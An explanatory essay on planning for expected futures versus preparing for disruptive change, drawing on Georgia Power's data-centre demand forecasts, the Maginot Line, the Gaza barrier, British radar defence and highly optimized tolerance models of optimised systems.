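# Planning for expected futures versus preparing for disruptive technological change

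## What is the difference between planning for the expected future and preparing for a break in it?

Governments, companies and armies plan years ahead, and many of their plans depend on how they expect technology to develop. A technology's *default trajectory* is the path it will follow if present trends continue. A *break* is a departure from that path large enough to make existing plans wrong. Planning for the expected future means choosing whatever works best on the default trajectory. Preparing for a break means giving up some money or efficiency now so that, if a break comes, the plan still works or people can replace it quickly. Military and business planners have long faced this choice. Because of artificial intelligence, so do people who never thought of themselves as planning around AI, such as those who run electricity companies.

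### A power plan and the assumptions in it

In January 2022 Georgia Power, a monopoly electricity supplier in the US state of Georgia, filed the long-range plan that state law requires at least every three years. The company expected demand to grow by less than 400 megawatts (MW) between the winters of 2023/24 and 2030/31. Twenty-one months later, its *2023 Integrated Resource Plan Update* (2023) raised the forecast growth to 6,600 MW, about 17 times as much.

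Before 2021 the company won about 100 MW of large new projects in an average year. In 2022 it won 2,197 MW, and some single projects now exceeded 1,000 MW. Part of the increase came from factories and much of the rest from data centres. In its 2022 plan the company had expected no significant growth from data centres, according to a later ruling by the state's utility regulator, the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity*.

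A *planning assumption* is a belief about the future that must be true for a plan to work, whether or not anyone has written it down. Georgia Power's 2022 plan contained several, and they depended on one another. The company assumed that demand would follow historical trends. It therefore assumed that it would need no new capacity until the winter of 2028/29, which left plenty of time for competitive tenders. It also assumed that it could close two coal-fired units at its Bowen plant at the end of 2027.

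Once the first belief proved wrong, the others no longer held. Georgia Power now needed new capacity three years earlier, by the winter of 2025/26. A tender in Georgia takes two to two and a half years, so even one started immediately would have finished around November 2025, too late to build anything for that winter. Other utilities in the region had been buying up the spare power stations. Georgia Power asked for exceptions to the tender rules and bought 750 MW from its sister company in Mississippi, which had planned to retire some of that capacity. It also proposed new gas turbines and, for planning purposes, postponed the closure of the Bowen coal units to the end of 2035.

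Georgia Power says in its defence that it used the data available in 2022 and could not have projected demand from industries with no history. That seems fair, but a plan built on a reasonable forecast can still be *brittle*, meaning that it works well in expected conditions and fails badly outside them. A *robust* plan works acceptably across many different futures, even if it is not the best plan for any one of them. With an *adaptive* plan, the makers say in advance what they will watch and how they will change the plan in response. Georgia's rules did require the company to reopen its plan when the forecast moved, which is a weak form of adaptation, but reopening the plan did not give it anything ready to build. By the time the company knew about the demand, the cheaper and slower options were no longer available.

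The assumptions that matter most in a plan are both "load-bearing" (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable to events, according to Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a handbook that grew out of work for the US military. The worst are also implicit. Dewar's example is a man who plans a romantic dinner at a restaurant with a seafood menu and never asks whether his guest eats seafood. Once someone states the assumption, he can check it with a phone call. Organisations have more trouble, because an assumption that was explicit when a plan was new can go unnoticed once the plan succeeds and becomes standard procedure. In late 2000 Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to depend on an indefinite economic boom. The planner was taken aback but agreed to look at a couple of downturns. The market fell before the company had properly done so.

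### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Georgia Power did prepare for one sort of surprise. Like other utilities, it keeps more capacity than it expects to need, and in 2022 its winter target was 26 per cent above the expected peak. The company later defended that target with a study that used 50 years of weather data and added an allowance for ordinary forecasting error. This is planning for *risk* in the sense the economist Frank Knight gave the word in 1921. Nobody knows whether next January will be bitterly cold, but people can estimate the odds from past winters.

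Even these odds can be less reliable than they look. The *Public Interest Advocacy Staff’s Brief in Support of Its Proposed Final Order*, filed by the Georgia Public Service Commission staff in July 2025, reports that leaving out the weather of a single month in 1985 cut the required winter reserve by 2.5 per cent. There was at least a weather record to argue about, but there was no such record for the new data centres. The reserve could not have covered them anyway, because 26 per cent of the company's earlier forecast peak of roughly 16,000 MW for 2030/31 is about 4,100 MW, and the forecast rose by more than 6,000 MW.

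The name for this harder condition is *deep uncertainty*. As the American research organisation RAND defines it in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. Any of these is enough, and the Georgia dispute of 2025 had them all:

- **How the system works.** A developer who announces a data centre may never build it, or may build it in another state. Georgia Power's model gave data-centre projects a higher rate of completion than other industries, and the regulator's staff found no sufficient justification for that.
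- **The odds.** From one large tender the company wanted about 8,000 MW of new capacity and the staff recommended 6,000. The staff called every load forecast in the case "speculative", their own included, for want of history.
- **The values.** Too little capacity would mean turning customers away. Too much would leave existing customers paying for idle plants. No statistical method can say how much of one harm is worth how much of the other.

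More computation does not solve the problem. Georgia Power ran hundreds of thousands of simulations to produce probability distributions for its 2023 forecast. Yet the Georgia Public Service Commission staff pointed out that, in the model behind its 2025 plan, the company set each project's chance of success subjectively. A distribution built from such inputs looks like known odds but is only as good as the guesses used to produce it.

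### How people can be surprised by a technology they know about

The pattern seen in local electricity demand also occurs at the level of nations. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper published by the Hoover Institution at Stanford University in May 2026, Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a development in or around technology that "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate[s] core planning assumptions", alters a strategic domain, and thereby calls for a major response.

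Under this definition, the people surprised are the decision makers responsible for policy, and they can be surprised by something specialists saw coming. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1, for example, shocked Washington in 2025 but not most AI researchers. Leaders also have some say in whether a surprise was strategic, as Langan Riekhof and Lin concede, because it counts as strategic only if it warrants a major response. The term is therefore a poor guide to how much the world has changed. It is clearer to use "break" for a change in the technology's path and "surprise" for the state of mind of those who had planned on that path.

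Langan Riekhof and Lin sort technological surprises into six kinds. Behind each of their examples one can find the assumption that gave way.

| Kind of surprise | Example | What people had assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence of new science | The discovery in 1982 of prions, infectious agents made of protein, which later forced changes in food and blood safety | Infection requires DNA or RNA |
| Timing | The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949 | A Soviet bomb was still years away |
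| New application | Hobby drones that spot artillery targets and drop grenades in Ukraine | Small units have no precise air power of their own |
| Fast diffusion | Facebook's growth within about a decade into a source of news in many countries | It was a way for college students to communicate |
| Late side effects | The discovery that asbestos, a useful industrial material, causes cancer | A material that does its job well is safe |
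| Cascades | The internet's spread through personal computers, smartphones and wireless networks, and the polarising platforms that followed | It was a network for linking shared mainframe computers |

Only the first row requires a technology that nobody knew about. Physicists everywhere understood in 1949 that a second country could build an atomic bomb, but American planners were wrong about the date. Today's planners may make the same mistake with a large quantum computer. Many experts expect such a machine to break current encryption eventually, so an agency that has the year wrong could be as exposed as one that has never heard of the idea. Langan Riekhof and Lin think surprise from emergence is becoming less likely because so much research is now public. They see greater danger in unplanned uses and slow systemic effects.

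Emergence also produces the most false alarms. One was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could happen at ordinary temperatures, which would have overturned both physics and the energy business if anyone had been able to reproduce it. A government that reorganised itself after every announced breakthrough would waste a lot of money.

Georgia's case belongs in the rows for diffusion and timing. Data centres were already familiar in January 2022, but the company did not foresee how many were coming, how large they would be or how soon they would arrive.

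### Forecasting better, or surviving a bad forecast

People draw opposite lessons from a failure like this one. Some conclude that planners need a better forecast, so they should collect more data, model the new industry, and choose the plan that does best in the future that now looks most likely. RAND calls this approach "predict-then-act". Others conclude that forecasts of this kind will keep failing, so planners should start with a proposed plan and test it against a wide range of plausible futures, including the forecast one. They then look for the conditions in which the plan fails and change it until the failures are tolerable. Robust decision making is the best known of several methods that work this way.

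Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty, prediction-based advice can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions, because experts and decision makers alike are "sure to be surprised". Lempert writes as an advocate for RAND, which promotes alternatives to prediction-based methods.

One advantage of planning for the expected case is that it is usually right. Georgia Power extrapolated from history, which worked when its large new projects came to about 100 MW a year and would have kept working if the data centres had gone elsewhere. Dewar concedes that assumption-based planning is unlikely to uncover much, or add much robustness, in a fairly stable world. A single forecast also helps people coordinate. Grid engineers, bidders for contracts and the managers of ageing coal plants can all work to the same number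 without consulting one another, and a regulator can hold a hearing on whether the number is sound, which would be much harder with forty scenarios.

Planning for the expected future is also cheaper on average when a break is unlikely enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lean plan costs 10 if the default trajectory holds and 100 if it breaks, while a sturdier plan costs 20 and 30. If the chance of a break is one in twenty, the lean plan costs 14.5 on average and the sturdier one 20.5. With *p* as the chance of a break, the average costs are 10 + 90*p* and 20 + 10*p*, which are equal when *p* is one in eight. At one in five, the sturdier plan costs less, 22 compared with 28. Anyone who knows the odds can choose between the plans with this arithmetic. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot tell whether the chance of a break is above or below one in eight. This is the reason to look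 for another way of choosing, more than any general preference for caution.

Few people hold either position in its pure form. Langan Riekhof and Lin want better foresight, through methods such as constant scanning of patents and papers and exercises in which scientists play the competitor. They also want response plans that officials have rehearsed and an official devil's advocate who argues for preparing against unlikely events. The Hoover Institution's page on the same project calls forecasting surprise "only half the challenge". In practice, people disagree about how much to spend on forecasting and how much on preparation, and about what to do when a forecast and a safeguard compete for the same money.

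Georgia's regulators faced that choice in 2025. Their staff suggested a compromise if the commissioners wanted more than 6,000 MW from the tender. The company could build up to 2,000 MW extra, but could charge customers for the construction only once demand required the plants. This would have protected households whichever forecast proved right. In December, under a settlement between the company and the staff, the commission approved nearly 10,000 MW from the tender and a supplementary package. Fortune (2025) reported a construction cost of $16.3 billion and a staff estimate that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the coming decades. The company and the commission pledged that large users would more than cover their costs. Opponents called the approval a risky bet on demand that might never appear.

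So far the demand has appeared. Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026), a quarterly filing the commission requires so it can monitor the forecast, lists contracts and formal requests for 12,400 MW by the end of March, with construction begun on projects totaling 8,500 MW. Swartz (2026) reported in *Southern Company's data center pipeline keeps filling up* that by July, Georgia Power's parent company said customers had already claimed more than all the new capacity. On this evidence the revised forecast looks much better than its critics feared, but the bills will run for decades, and two or three years of strong demand cannot show whether building the capacity was the right decision.

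The next assumption to fail may be about regulation rather than electricity demand. In its 2023 filing, Georgia Power repeatedly credited the state's "constructive regulatory environment", and the five commissioners who approved the expansion were all Republicans. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats a majority on the commission, and Swartz (2026), in *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings*, expects disputes over power bills and clean energy.

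## What do the Maginot Line and other fixed defences show?

Fixed defences are a hard test of planning for the expected future because their builders usually discover a forecasting error during the attack. By then they have spent years and large sums preparing for one kind of assault, and they cannot move the fortifications to meet another. Georgia Power, by contrast, discovered its error about two years before the winter in which it would have run short, and it could buy power from a neighbour in the meantime.

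The Maginot Line, which German armies went around in 1940, is the standard example of a failed fixed defence, although popular accounts get the cause of the failure wrong. Israel's barrier around Gaza failed in a partly similar way in 2023. British planners began the 1930s with an assumption about air attack at least as bad as any the French made, but their defences held in 1940. The three cases can be compared by asking what the planners assumed, what the defence did as designed, what broke, and what was missing when it broke.

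### France, 1930 to 1940

The Maginot Line was a chain of forts along the French border with Germany. It was named after André Maginot, the war minister who secured much of the money. France built it largely because it was short of soldiers. In 1928 the government cut compulsory military service to one year. The peacetime army could now guard the frontier and train recruits, but it could fight a war only after calling up its reservists, and French generals feared a sudden German attack before the call-up was complete. *Contingency Plans for War in Western Europe, 1920-1940*, a RAND study by Jacobsen, Levine and Schwabe (1985), found that available resources shaped the war plans of the period far more than assessments of the threat did.

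The Maginot Line's forts had to hold for about three weeks while the army mobilised, and they protected the mines and factories of Lorraine. The historian Alan Allport says the point of the line was to channel any German offensive towards Belgium, where the French could meet it on a narrow front outside France (*Allport Article on Persistent Myths about France's Maginot Line*, Maxwell School, 2025).

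Passmore's *What Was The Maginot Line?* says that laws of 1930 and 1934 paid for 19 large artillery forts and 32 smaller infantry forts. The biggest, Hackenberg, had a crew of about 1,000 and tunnels up to 96 metres underground. Ng's *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”* puts the cost of the Line at about 5.3 billion francs, while History Today's review of Passmore's *The Maginot Line* puts it at around six billion. Either figure is less than half of the 14 billion francs that the government approved for new arms in 1936, and it approved another 12 billion for artillery and anti-aircraft guns in 1938. The common complaint that the Line used up the money for tanks is therefore weak. In 1940 France had 3,254 tanks on its north-eastern front and Germany had 2,439, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018).

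The strong forts did not continue along the Belgian border. The water table there was high, the industrial towns around Lille stood in the way, and a wall might have made the Belgians doubt that France would help them. French generals planned instead to send their best mobile divisions into Belgium and stop the Germans there. An agreement of 1920 let the two armies prepare for this together, until Belgium declared itself neutral in 1936 and refused entry to French troops. After that, the French would have to wait for a German invasion and then race the invaders to a defensive line. In November 1939 the commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, drew up a plan to advance to the River Dyle in central Belgium. In March 1940 he extended the advance to Breda in the Netherlands.

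The Ardennes, a region of wooded hills and narrow winding roads, lay between the strong forts and the Belgian plain, with the River Meuse behind it. The French high command put some of its weakest divisions there because it believed that a large army could cross the region only slowly, leaving time to send reinforcements. In Dewar's terms this was a load-bearing assumption, and several people had tried to estimate how long a crossing would take.

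| Who made the estimate | Time for a German army to reach the Meuse |
|---|---|
| French high command | Nine days to two weeks |
| General Prételat, after a French exercise in 1938 | 60 hours |
| German staff, after a map exercise | Nine days |
| Heinz Guderian, the German tank commander | Four days |
| Actual time, 10–12 May 1940 | About 57 hours |

The belief was understandable, since German staff officers came to much the same figure. But the French command can be faulted because it already had a better estimate from the 1938 exercise. In that exercise the defence collapsed so completely that officers wondered whether publishing the result would damage morale.

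The French centre was safe only if reserves could get there before the Germans crossed the river. The Germans crossed much sooner than expected, and Gamelin had already made his reserves slower to arrive. The Seventh Army, the strongest part of his reserve, had been near Reims, within reach of most of the front. He moved it to the far northern end of the line so that it could advance to Breda. General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, complained that this stripped away his reserves when the main German attack might come in the centre. Gamelin replied that abandoning the Netherlands was out of the question. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, attributes the decision to Gamelin's preoccupation with the number of divisions, since he thought he needed the 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch ones to match the Germans.

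On 10 May the Germans invaded the Low Countries, and the Allies carried out their plan almost exactly. Two days later the main German force came out of the Ardennes at Sedan, about 240 kilometres south of the best Allied troops, and on 13 May it crossed the Meuse. By 20 May German tanks had reached the Channel and cut off the armies in Belgium. When Gamelin was told to counterattack, he asked, "With what? I have no more reserves." According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he did have reserves but had scattered them along the front. By Ng's count, 36 French divisions were on the Maginot Line, facing about 19 German ones.

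The Line did most of what its builders wanted. It covered the mobilisation of September 1939 and helped to push the German attack north. Some garrisons held out until early July 1940, after France had signed an armistice. On 14 June six German divisions attacked one of the Line's weaker stretches, between Saint-Avold and Puttelange, and forced the French to retreat, but by then France had already lost the decisive battle.

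### What historians blame for the defeat

In the popular account of France's quick defeat, the French hid behind a wall and lost the will to fight. Robert Doughty, an American officer and historian, came fairly close to this view in an early article. He wrote that the "Maginot Line complex", meaning a defensive strategy and reliance on citizen-soldiers, contributed significantly to the defeat.

Doughty's later book *The Seeds of Disaster*, on which Ng draws heavily, concerns the French army's doctrine of "methodical battle". Senior commanders decided in advance how fast an attack would move, how long each halt would last and who could order the troops to move again. They wanted to avoid wasting lives after the losses of the First World War. The method suited a battle that ran to schedule, but it failed at Sedan, where most French tanks lacked radios, the armoured divisions kept running short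 of fuel, and their counterattacks came too slowly and separately to break the German bridgeheads. Allied pilots had seen armoured columns with bridging equipment in the Ardennes on 11 May. The front commander ordered the bombers to give priority to Sedan, but a local commander sent two-thirds of the air support to Belgium.

Ernest May's *Strange Victory* (2000) examines what the Allies thought the Germans would do. According to the Publishers Weekly review, May blames neither moral decay nor military ineffectiveness for France's defeat. Shuster reports May's finding that French intelligence had many clues to an attack through the Ardennes, but nobody put them together. Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, defends the doctrine but blames the French and British for carrying it out badly.

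In a new history, Passmore rejects the "Maginot mentality" as an explanation for France's defeat. Passmore writes that the advance into Belgium, which lost France the campaign, "owed much to a rejection of defensiveness". Fortification was always unpopular among French officers, according to *The Maginot Line*, Cardiff University's page on the research behind the book. In *Au contact*, Passmore (2025) also disputes that the French army was rigid, arguing that its infantry changed their tactics considerably while skirmishing in front of the Line in the winter of 1939–40, and that historians who generalise from the fighting on the Meuse are comparing elite German units with poor French ones.

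The historian Jeremy Black, in StrategyPage's *Book Review*, reports Passmore's view that the Line was modern and in the right place but had too many men in it, partly because of an influential fortification lobby within the army. This seems the most useful criticism, because the forts should have freed troops for use elsewhere but ended up tying them down. May's account helps to explain why the attack surprised the French, and Doughty's helps to explain why they recovered so slowly, without assuming that the whole nation was hiding behind the Line.

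Gamelin's forecast was also right for several months. The first three German drafts, written between October 1939 and January 1940, sent the main attack through Belgium, as he expected. Hitler thought this too predictable and adopted a bolder plan by General Erich von Manstein. Unlike Georgia Power's customers, an enemy studies plans for weak points. The stronger the French made one sector, the more reason the Germans had to attack another, so the success of the Line made the untested assumption about the Ardennes more dangerous.

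### The Gaza barrier, 2014 to 2023

Israel's barrier was also a response to the previous war. In 2014 the Israeli army found extensive tunnels running from Gaza into Israel. Israel then built a barrier 40 miles long and about 20 feet high, with a deep layer of concrete underground to block tunnels, and finished it in December 2021. PBS's *Failure at the Fence*, a documentary made with the Washington Post, describes towers with cameras, radar and infrared sensors, and others with remote-controlled machine guns. Seven balloons carried more cameras.

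The Jerusalem Post, reporting an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12, puts the barrier's budget at about 5 billion shekels. Only 122 million, less than 2.5 per cent, went on the fence above ground. Planners had assumed that attackers would come through tunnels or in small groups. Dany Tirza, a retired colonel who once headed the military's fence administration, told PBS that the barrier was not designed to stop an army. An officer told N12 that it was meant only to delay attackers for 15 minutes. The Defence Ministry says the fence met its requirement, which was to stop infiltration and did not cover a mass breach with explosives. But at the inauguration, the defence minister had described a wall of iron between residents and Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza.

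The barrier seems to have worked underground. The ministry says that it disrupted more than 30 tunnels and prevented new ones. Hamas attacked above ground on 7 October 2023. At about 6:30 in the morning it began firing thousands of rockets, while small drones dropped explosives on the cameras and remote-controlled guns. Some fighters used rocket-propelled grenades, and others flew over on paragliders. Within minutes they had broken through in about 30 places. More than a thousand fighters entered Israel. The attackers killed around 1,200 people and took 240 hostages.

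The drones were cheap compared with what they attacked, and they are an example of the "new applications" that Langan Riekhof and Lin describe. The PBS team verified video of attacks on at least two of the gun towers but could not tell how badly damaged many of the installations were. The drones did not need to destroy every tower. The whole area depended on one control system, Tirza said, and Hamas managed to cut it. Three of the seven balloons were already out of service. Helicopters arrived but could not fire, because nobody on the ground could tell the pilots which people were Israeli soldiers.

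There were also too few soldiers. *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023* (Wagner, 2024) reports that the division responsible for Gaza had sent three battalions to the West Bank weeks earlier, leaving three experienced but understrength battalions and a newer armoured one. It attributes the move to unrest in the West Bank, a government that wanted to please its supporters there, and a belief that Hamas did not want a war, rather than to trust in the fence. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 14 tanks had crews that morning, and the army had limited how far tanks could drive to save on running costs.

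The Israeli army had held a copy of Hamas's plan for a mass ground attack for years, but the Gaza division thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities. An adviser on tunnel warfare told N12 that he had suggested an exercise in which someone would play Hamas and try to breach the wall, but he did not think it ever took place. Hamas did run tests, and a week before the attack, by N12's account, its fighters blew up a beam critical to the fence's structure and the army did not respond.

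A former chief engineering officer of the army, who investigated the barrier's failure, compared it with the Maginot Line and said that long, expensive projects create overconfidence. The evidence for this is still much weaker for Gaza than for 1940, though the claim may be true. Wagner wrote in January 2024, relied almost entirely on media reports from a country with military censorship, and suspected that someone had chosen the leaks to keep attention on the army's mistakes rather than the politicians'. The army calls some of N12's claims manipulative.

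### British air defence, 1932 to 1940

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, who had twice been British prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". This was a reasonable conclusion given the technology of the time. Jacobsen and colleagues explain that without early warning, fighters could intercept a raid only if they were already in the air, and that British planners reckoned they needed six squadrons to keep one aloft. At that rate, the 42 fighter squadrons Britain had in 1940 could have kept only seven in the air.

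Other parts of the reasoning were much worse. Planners expected 50 casualties for every ton of bombs, a figure taken from fragmentary First World War evidence that nobody had examined critically. Since defence looked hopeless, the government put most of its air rearmament into bombers, hoping the threat of retaliation would deter an attack.

The six-to-one calculation depended on a lack of warning, and scientists found a way to provide warning. On 26 February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins showed that radio waves from a BBC transmitter at Daventry would reflect detectably off a bomber several miles away. In December the Treasury approved £60,000 for five radar stations on the coast. This was a good example of a *hedge*, a limited investment that is useful mainly if the default trajectory breaks. The default trajectory here was the bomber's growing advantage. The sum was tiny for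 a defence ministry, so Britain would have lost very little if the stations had failed.

Radar alone would not have been enough, because pilots in the air could not use reports directly from coastal stations. The Royal Air Force set up Fighter Command in 1936 under Hugh Dowding, and officers at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London, began practising interceptions before the radar chain was ready. In the resulting system, radar operators telephoned their sightings to a central headquarters, where staff sorted them into a single picture on a map table. Local control rooms received this picture and directed pilots by radio, so fighters could wait on the ground until they were needed. Observers on the ground tracked raiders once they had crossed the coast. When war began in September 1939, about 20 radar stations were working, and two new fast fighters, the Hurricane and the Spitfire, were entering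 service.

The assumptions behind this system also proved wrong. The British had prepared mainly for bombers flying from Germany, too far for fighters to escort them. After the fall of France, German aircraft could take off from just across the Channel, and the bombers came with escorts. The daylight defence still held. Controllers could send squadrons wherever the Germans attacked, so they did not have to guess the route in advance. Britain also had a reserve, since it had sent only 14 of its 42 fighter squadrons to France, none of them with Spitfires. Ng criticises this decision because France badly needed the aircraft, but thinks it is hard to say whether more of them would have changed the outcome there.

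The British lacked a way to fight at night. From September 1940 the Germans increasingly bombed after dark, when observers could not follow the aircraft and pilots could rarely find them. The raids had killed around 40,000 civilians by the following May.

The bet on deterrence also did badly. When the RAF began to plan a bombing campaign in 1938, it found that its bombers were nearly defenceless on their own and could not hit targets accurately even by day. The same government produced both this expensive disappointment and a celebrated success in the same decade. The success came from funding a cheap alternative to the main plan, not from unusually good foresight.

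### How much three cases can prove

The two defences that failed had largely done what they were built to do. The Maginot Line covered French mobilisation and the Gaza barrier blocked tunnels, but in each case the attacker used another way in, and the forces that could have responded were elsewhere. British fighters were not tied to one route, and Dowding still had most of them in Britain.

The three cases also differ in whether people tested the critical assumption and what they did with the result. French generals tested theirs in 1938, got nearly the right answer and kept their plan. The Israeli army apparently never tried to break through its own fence. British officers tested radar and then rehearsed with it until the whole system worked. Testing alone didn't save Britain, because it also had the Channel, and its scientists were lucky that the physics allowed radar to work when a good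 test in 1935 might have shown that Baldwin was right.

A larger difficulty is that people choose such cases because they already know the outcome. Every plan has untested assumptions, including the plans that work, so finding one in a failed plan is weak evidence of how dangerous such assumptions usually are. Defences that deter an attack leave no battle to study. To estimate how often fixed defences fail, a researcher would need a list of all of them, including those that were never attacked.

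The French case also shows how much a reputation can depend on the other side's choices. If the Germans had kept their January plan, they would have met the best Allied armies in Belgium. History Today's reviewer thinks that attack would have been less immediately disastrous for France, and historians might now praise Gamelin for seeing where it would come.

Wagner suggests that judging intelligence professionals more on their process than on the result would partly avoid the problem of hindsight. If planners are judged the same way, Gamelin cannot be faulted merely for expecting an attack through Belgium. But sending away his central reserve would have been a mistake even if the Germans had never come through the Ardennes, because the general who would need it had objected and a French army exercise had shown that an attacker might get through the Ardennes in less than three days.

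The alternatives had drawbacks that are easy to forget now. Keeping the Seventh Army near Reims would have meant giving up the attempt to join forces with the Dutch, whose ten divisions Gamelin believed he needed. Battalions kept at Gaza would have been unavailable in the West Bank, where the army expected trouble that month. A commander who holds troops back for an unlikely attack has fewer to meet a more likely one, and in most years the unlikely attack doesn't come.

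## Why does fitting a system to the expected case make it fragile?

The defeats of 1940 and 2023 each had several causes, so they cannot show how much of the harm came from preparing too closely for one kind of attack. Mathematical models can isolate that cause because they leave out others, such as slow generals and missing radios. In a model, the designer makes the best possible use of a forecast that turns out to be wrong, and we can then calculate the harm caused by the close fit.

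### A forest designed for known sparks

The best-known model of this kind is Carlson and Doyle's forest in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a square grid in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell. If the cell is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour and burns every tree connected to the first. The *yield* is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over all the places the spark might land.

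If the trees grow at random, adding more raises the yield only up to a point. Beyond a critical density, most trees belong to one connected mass, so a single spark can destroy nearly all of them and the yield falls towards zero. A designer can do much better by leaving thin lines of empty cells as firebreaks. Firebreaks take up land that could hold trees, so the designer wants as few as possible and has to decide where they will save the most trees.

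Carlson and Doyle modelled a forest as a grid of 32 by 32 cells, with sparks much more common towards one corner. They started with no trees and added them one at a time, always choosing the cell that gave the best expected yield. Yield here means the average share of the land still covered by trees after a spark. This method divided the trees into small patches where sparks were common and left large unbroken stands where they were rare, and the yield exceeded 0.9. Carlson and Doyle call this *highly optimized tolerance*, because the system copes very well with the disturbances it was optimised for.

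Now suppose that sparks begin to fall evenly over the whole grid. A stand ten times as large is ten times as likely to catch one, and the large stands have no firebreaks inside them. Carlson and Doyle report that, in a forest designed around a bell-shaped pattern of sparks, the frequency of fires then rises in proportion to their size, so the biggest fires are the most common. A random forest does not have this weakness, because its yield, though poor, is the same wherever the sparks fall.

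The optimised forest is also sensitive to small mistakes, since one tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire spread to the next patch. Carlson and Doyle note that a designer can guard against such flaws, or against several sparks at once, by accepting a lower yield, as engineers often do.

The designer got the high yield by removing firebreaks from areas where sparks were rare. That decision was not careless, but it causes the large fires when sparks start landing in those areas.

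### Ten units of protection and two routes

A much smaller model shows how the exposure grows with confidence. A defender divides ten units of protection between two routes, A and B, and an attack will come by one of them. The loss is 1 divided by the number of units on the attacked route, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. With five units the loss is 0.20, and with ten it is 0.10. This is a simple case of the model in Manning, Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, where a designer divides a fixed stock of resources among events with different probabilities.

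Call the chance of an attack on A *p*, and the units on the two routes *a* and *b*. The expected loss is *p*/*a* + (1 − *p*)/*b*. If the defender moves a very small amount of protection from B to A, the expected loss on A falls at the rate *p*/*a*² and the expected loss on B rises at the rate (1 − *p*)/*b*². While the first rate is larger, the move is worth making. The best split is therefore the one at which the two rates are equal:

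*a*/*b* = √*p* / √(1 − *p*)

The best split divides the units in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. If A is nine times as likely as B, it gets three times as many units, 7.5 against 2.5. The square root comes from assuming that doubling the protection halves the loss. Manning and colleagues find that in a two-dimensional forest, where doubling the protection cuts the loss to about a quarter, the shares follow cube roots instead, so the best split is more even.

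With the 7.5 to 2.5 split, the expected loss is 0.9/7.5 + 0.1/2.5 = 0.16. An even split gives 0.20 whatever the odds. But if the odds reverse, so that B has the 0.9 chance, the specialised split gives 0.1/7.5 + 0.9/2.5 = 0.37. Compared with an even split, specialising lowers the defender's expected loss by 0.04 if the odds are as expected, but raises it by 0.17 if they reverse.

The even split is the better choice on average if the chance of a reversal, *r*, is above about 19 per cent. The two plans perform equally well on average at that point, where 0.04 × (1 − *r*) = 0.173 × *r*. In general, the break-even chance is *x*/(1 + 2*x*), where *x* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

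| Forecast chance of attack on A | Best split, A to B | Loss if the forecast is right | Loss if the odds reverse | Chance of reversal above which an even split (loss 0.20) is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.3 to 3.7 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 23% |
| 0.90 | 7.5 to 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 9.1 to 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.09 | 8% |

A more confident forecast leads to a plan that does better if the forecast is right and far worse if it is wrong. Raising the forecast chance of an attack on A from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the expected loss by a quarter but almost triples the loss after a reversal. It also leaves less room for error. The 7.5 to 2.5 split, chosen for a forecast of 0.90, beats an even split as long as the true chance is above 75 per cent, so the forecast can be up to 15 percentage points too high. The split for 0.99 beats an even one only if the true chance is above 91 per cent, which reduces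 the margin to 8 points.

A statistician might object that the defender has done the sum wrong. If the defender puts the chance of an attack on A at 99 per cent, but also thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that the odds are the other way round, the combined estimate is about 91 per cent, and that figure should go into the formula. The best split would then be about 7.6 to 2.4, with an expected loss of 0.16, which is lower than for either the extreme split or the even one.

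This is correct, so optimising is harmless in itself if the probabilities include all the doubt there is. In practice, forecasts often come from a model of how the world works, and their stated confidence covers only errors within that model, just as Georgia Power's reserve covered only ordinary surprises. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can supply the missing 8 per cent either. The table is still useful, because a planner who cannot estimate the chance of a reversal may be able to say whether it is plausibly above one in twelve.

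### What a cautious design costs

An even split protects against a wrong forecast, but it sacrifices a lot of yield if the forecast deserves any trust. A designer can get much of the same protection while giving up much less. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) begins by noting that a forest designed for the highest average yield sometimes suffers a disastrous fire even when the sparks follow the expected pattern and the firebreaks are perfect, because a spark occasionally lands in one of the big stands. The paper compares this to a gambler who maximises total return and is certain to be ruined eventually.

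They therefore gave the designer a dislike of large losses. Losing half the forest is exactly twice as bad as losing a quarter in the original model, but more than twice as bad in theirs. At stronger settings, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield was 0.904 for the ordinary design, 0.900 for a cautious design and 0.888 for a still more cautious one. The designer thus gave up less than 2 per cent of the average yield and eliminated total losses.

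Newman and colleagues warn in a note that the loss from caution could be larger in other models, for example where firebreaks are expensive. They showed that their cautious forest survives bad luck within a known pattern of sparks, but the danger that matters most in a technological break is a change in the pattern itself. They only conjecture that the cautious forest would also do better after such a change, because its largest patches are smaller.

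The two-route model supports the conjecture. Suppose the defender gives large losses extra weight by minimising the expected square of the loss instead of the expected loss. With a forecast of 0.90, the split becomes 6.8 to 3.2. The expected loss rises only from 0.160 to 0.164, while the loss after a reversal falls from 0.37 to 0.29. With a forecast of 0.99, the expected loss rises from 0.120 to 0.126, and the loss after a reversal falls from 1.09 to 0.56.

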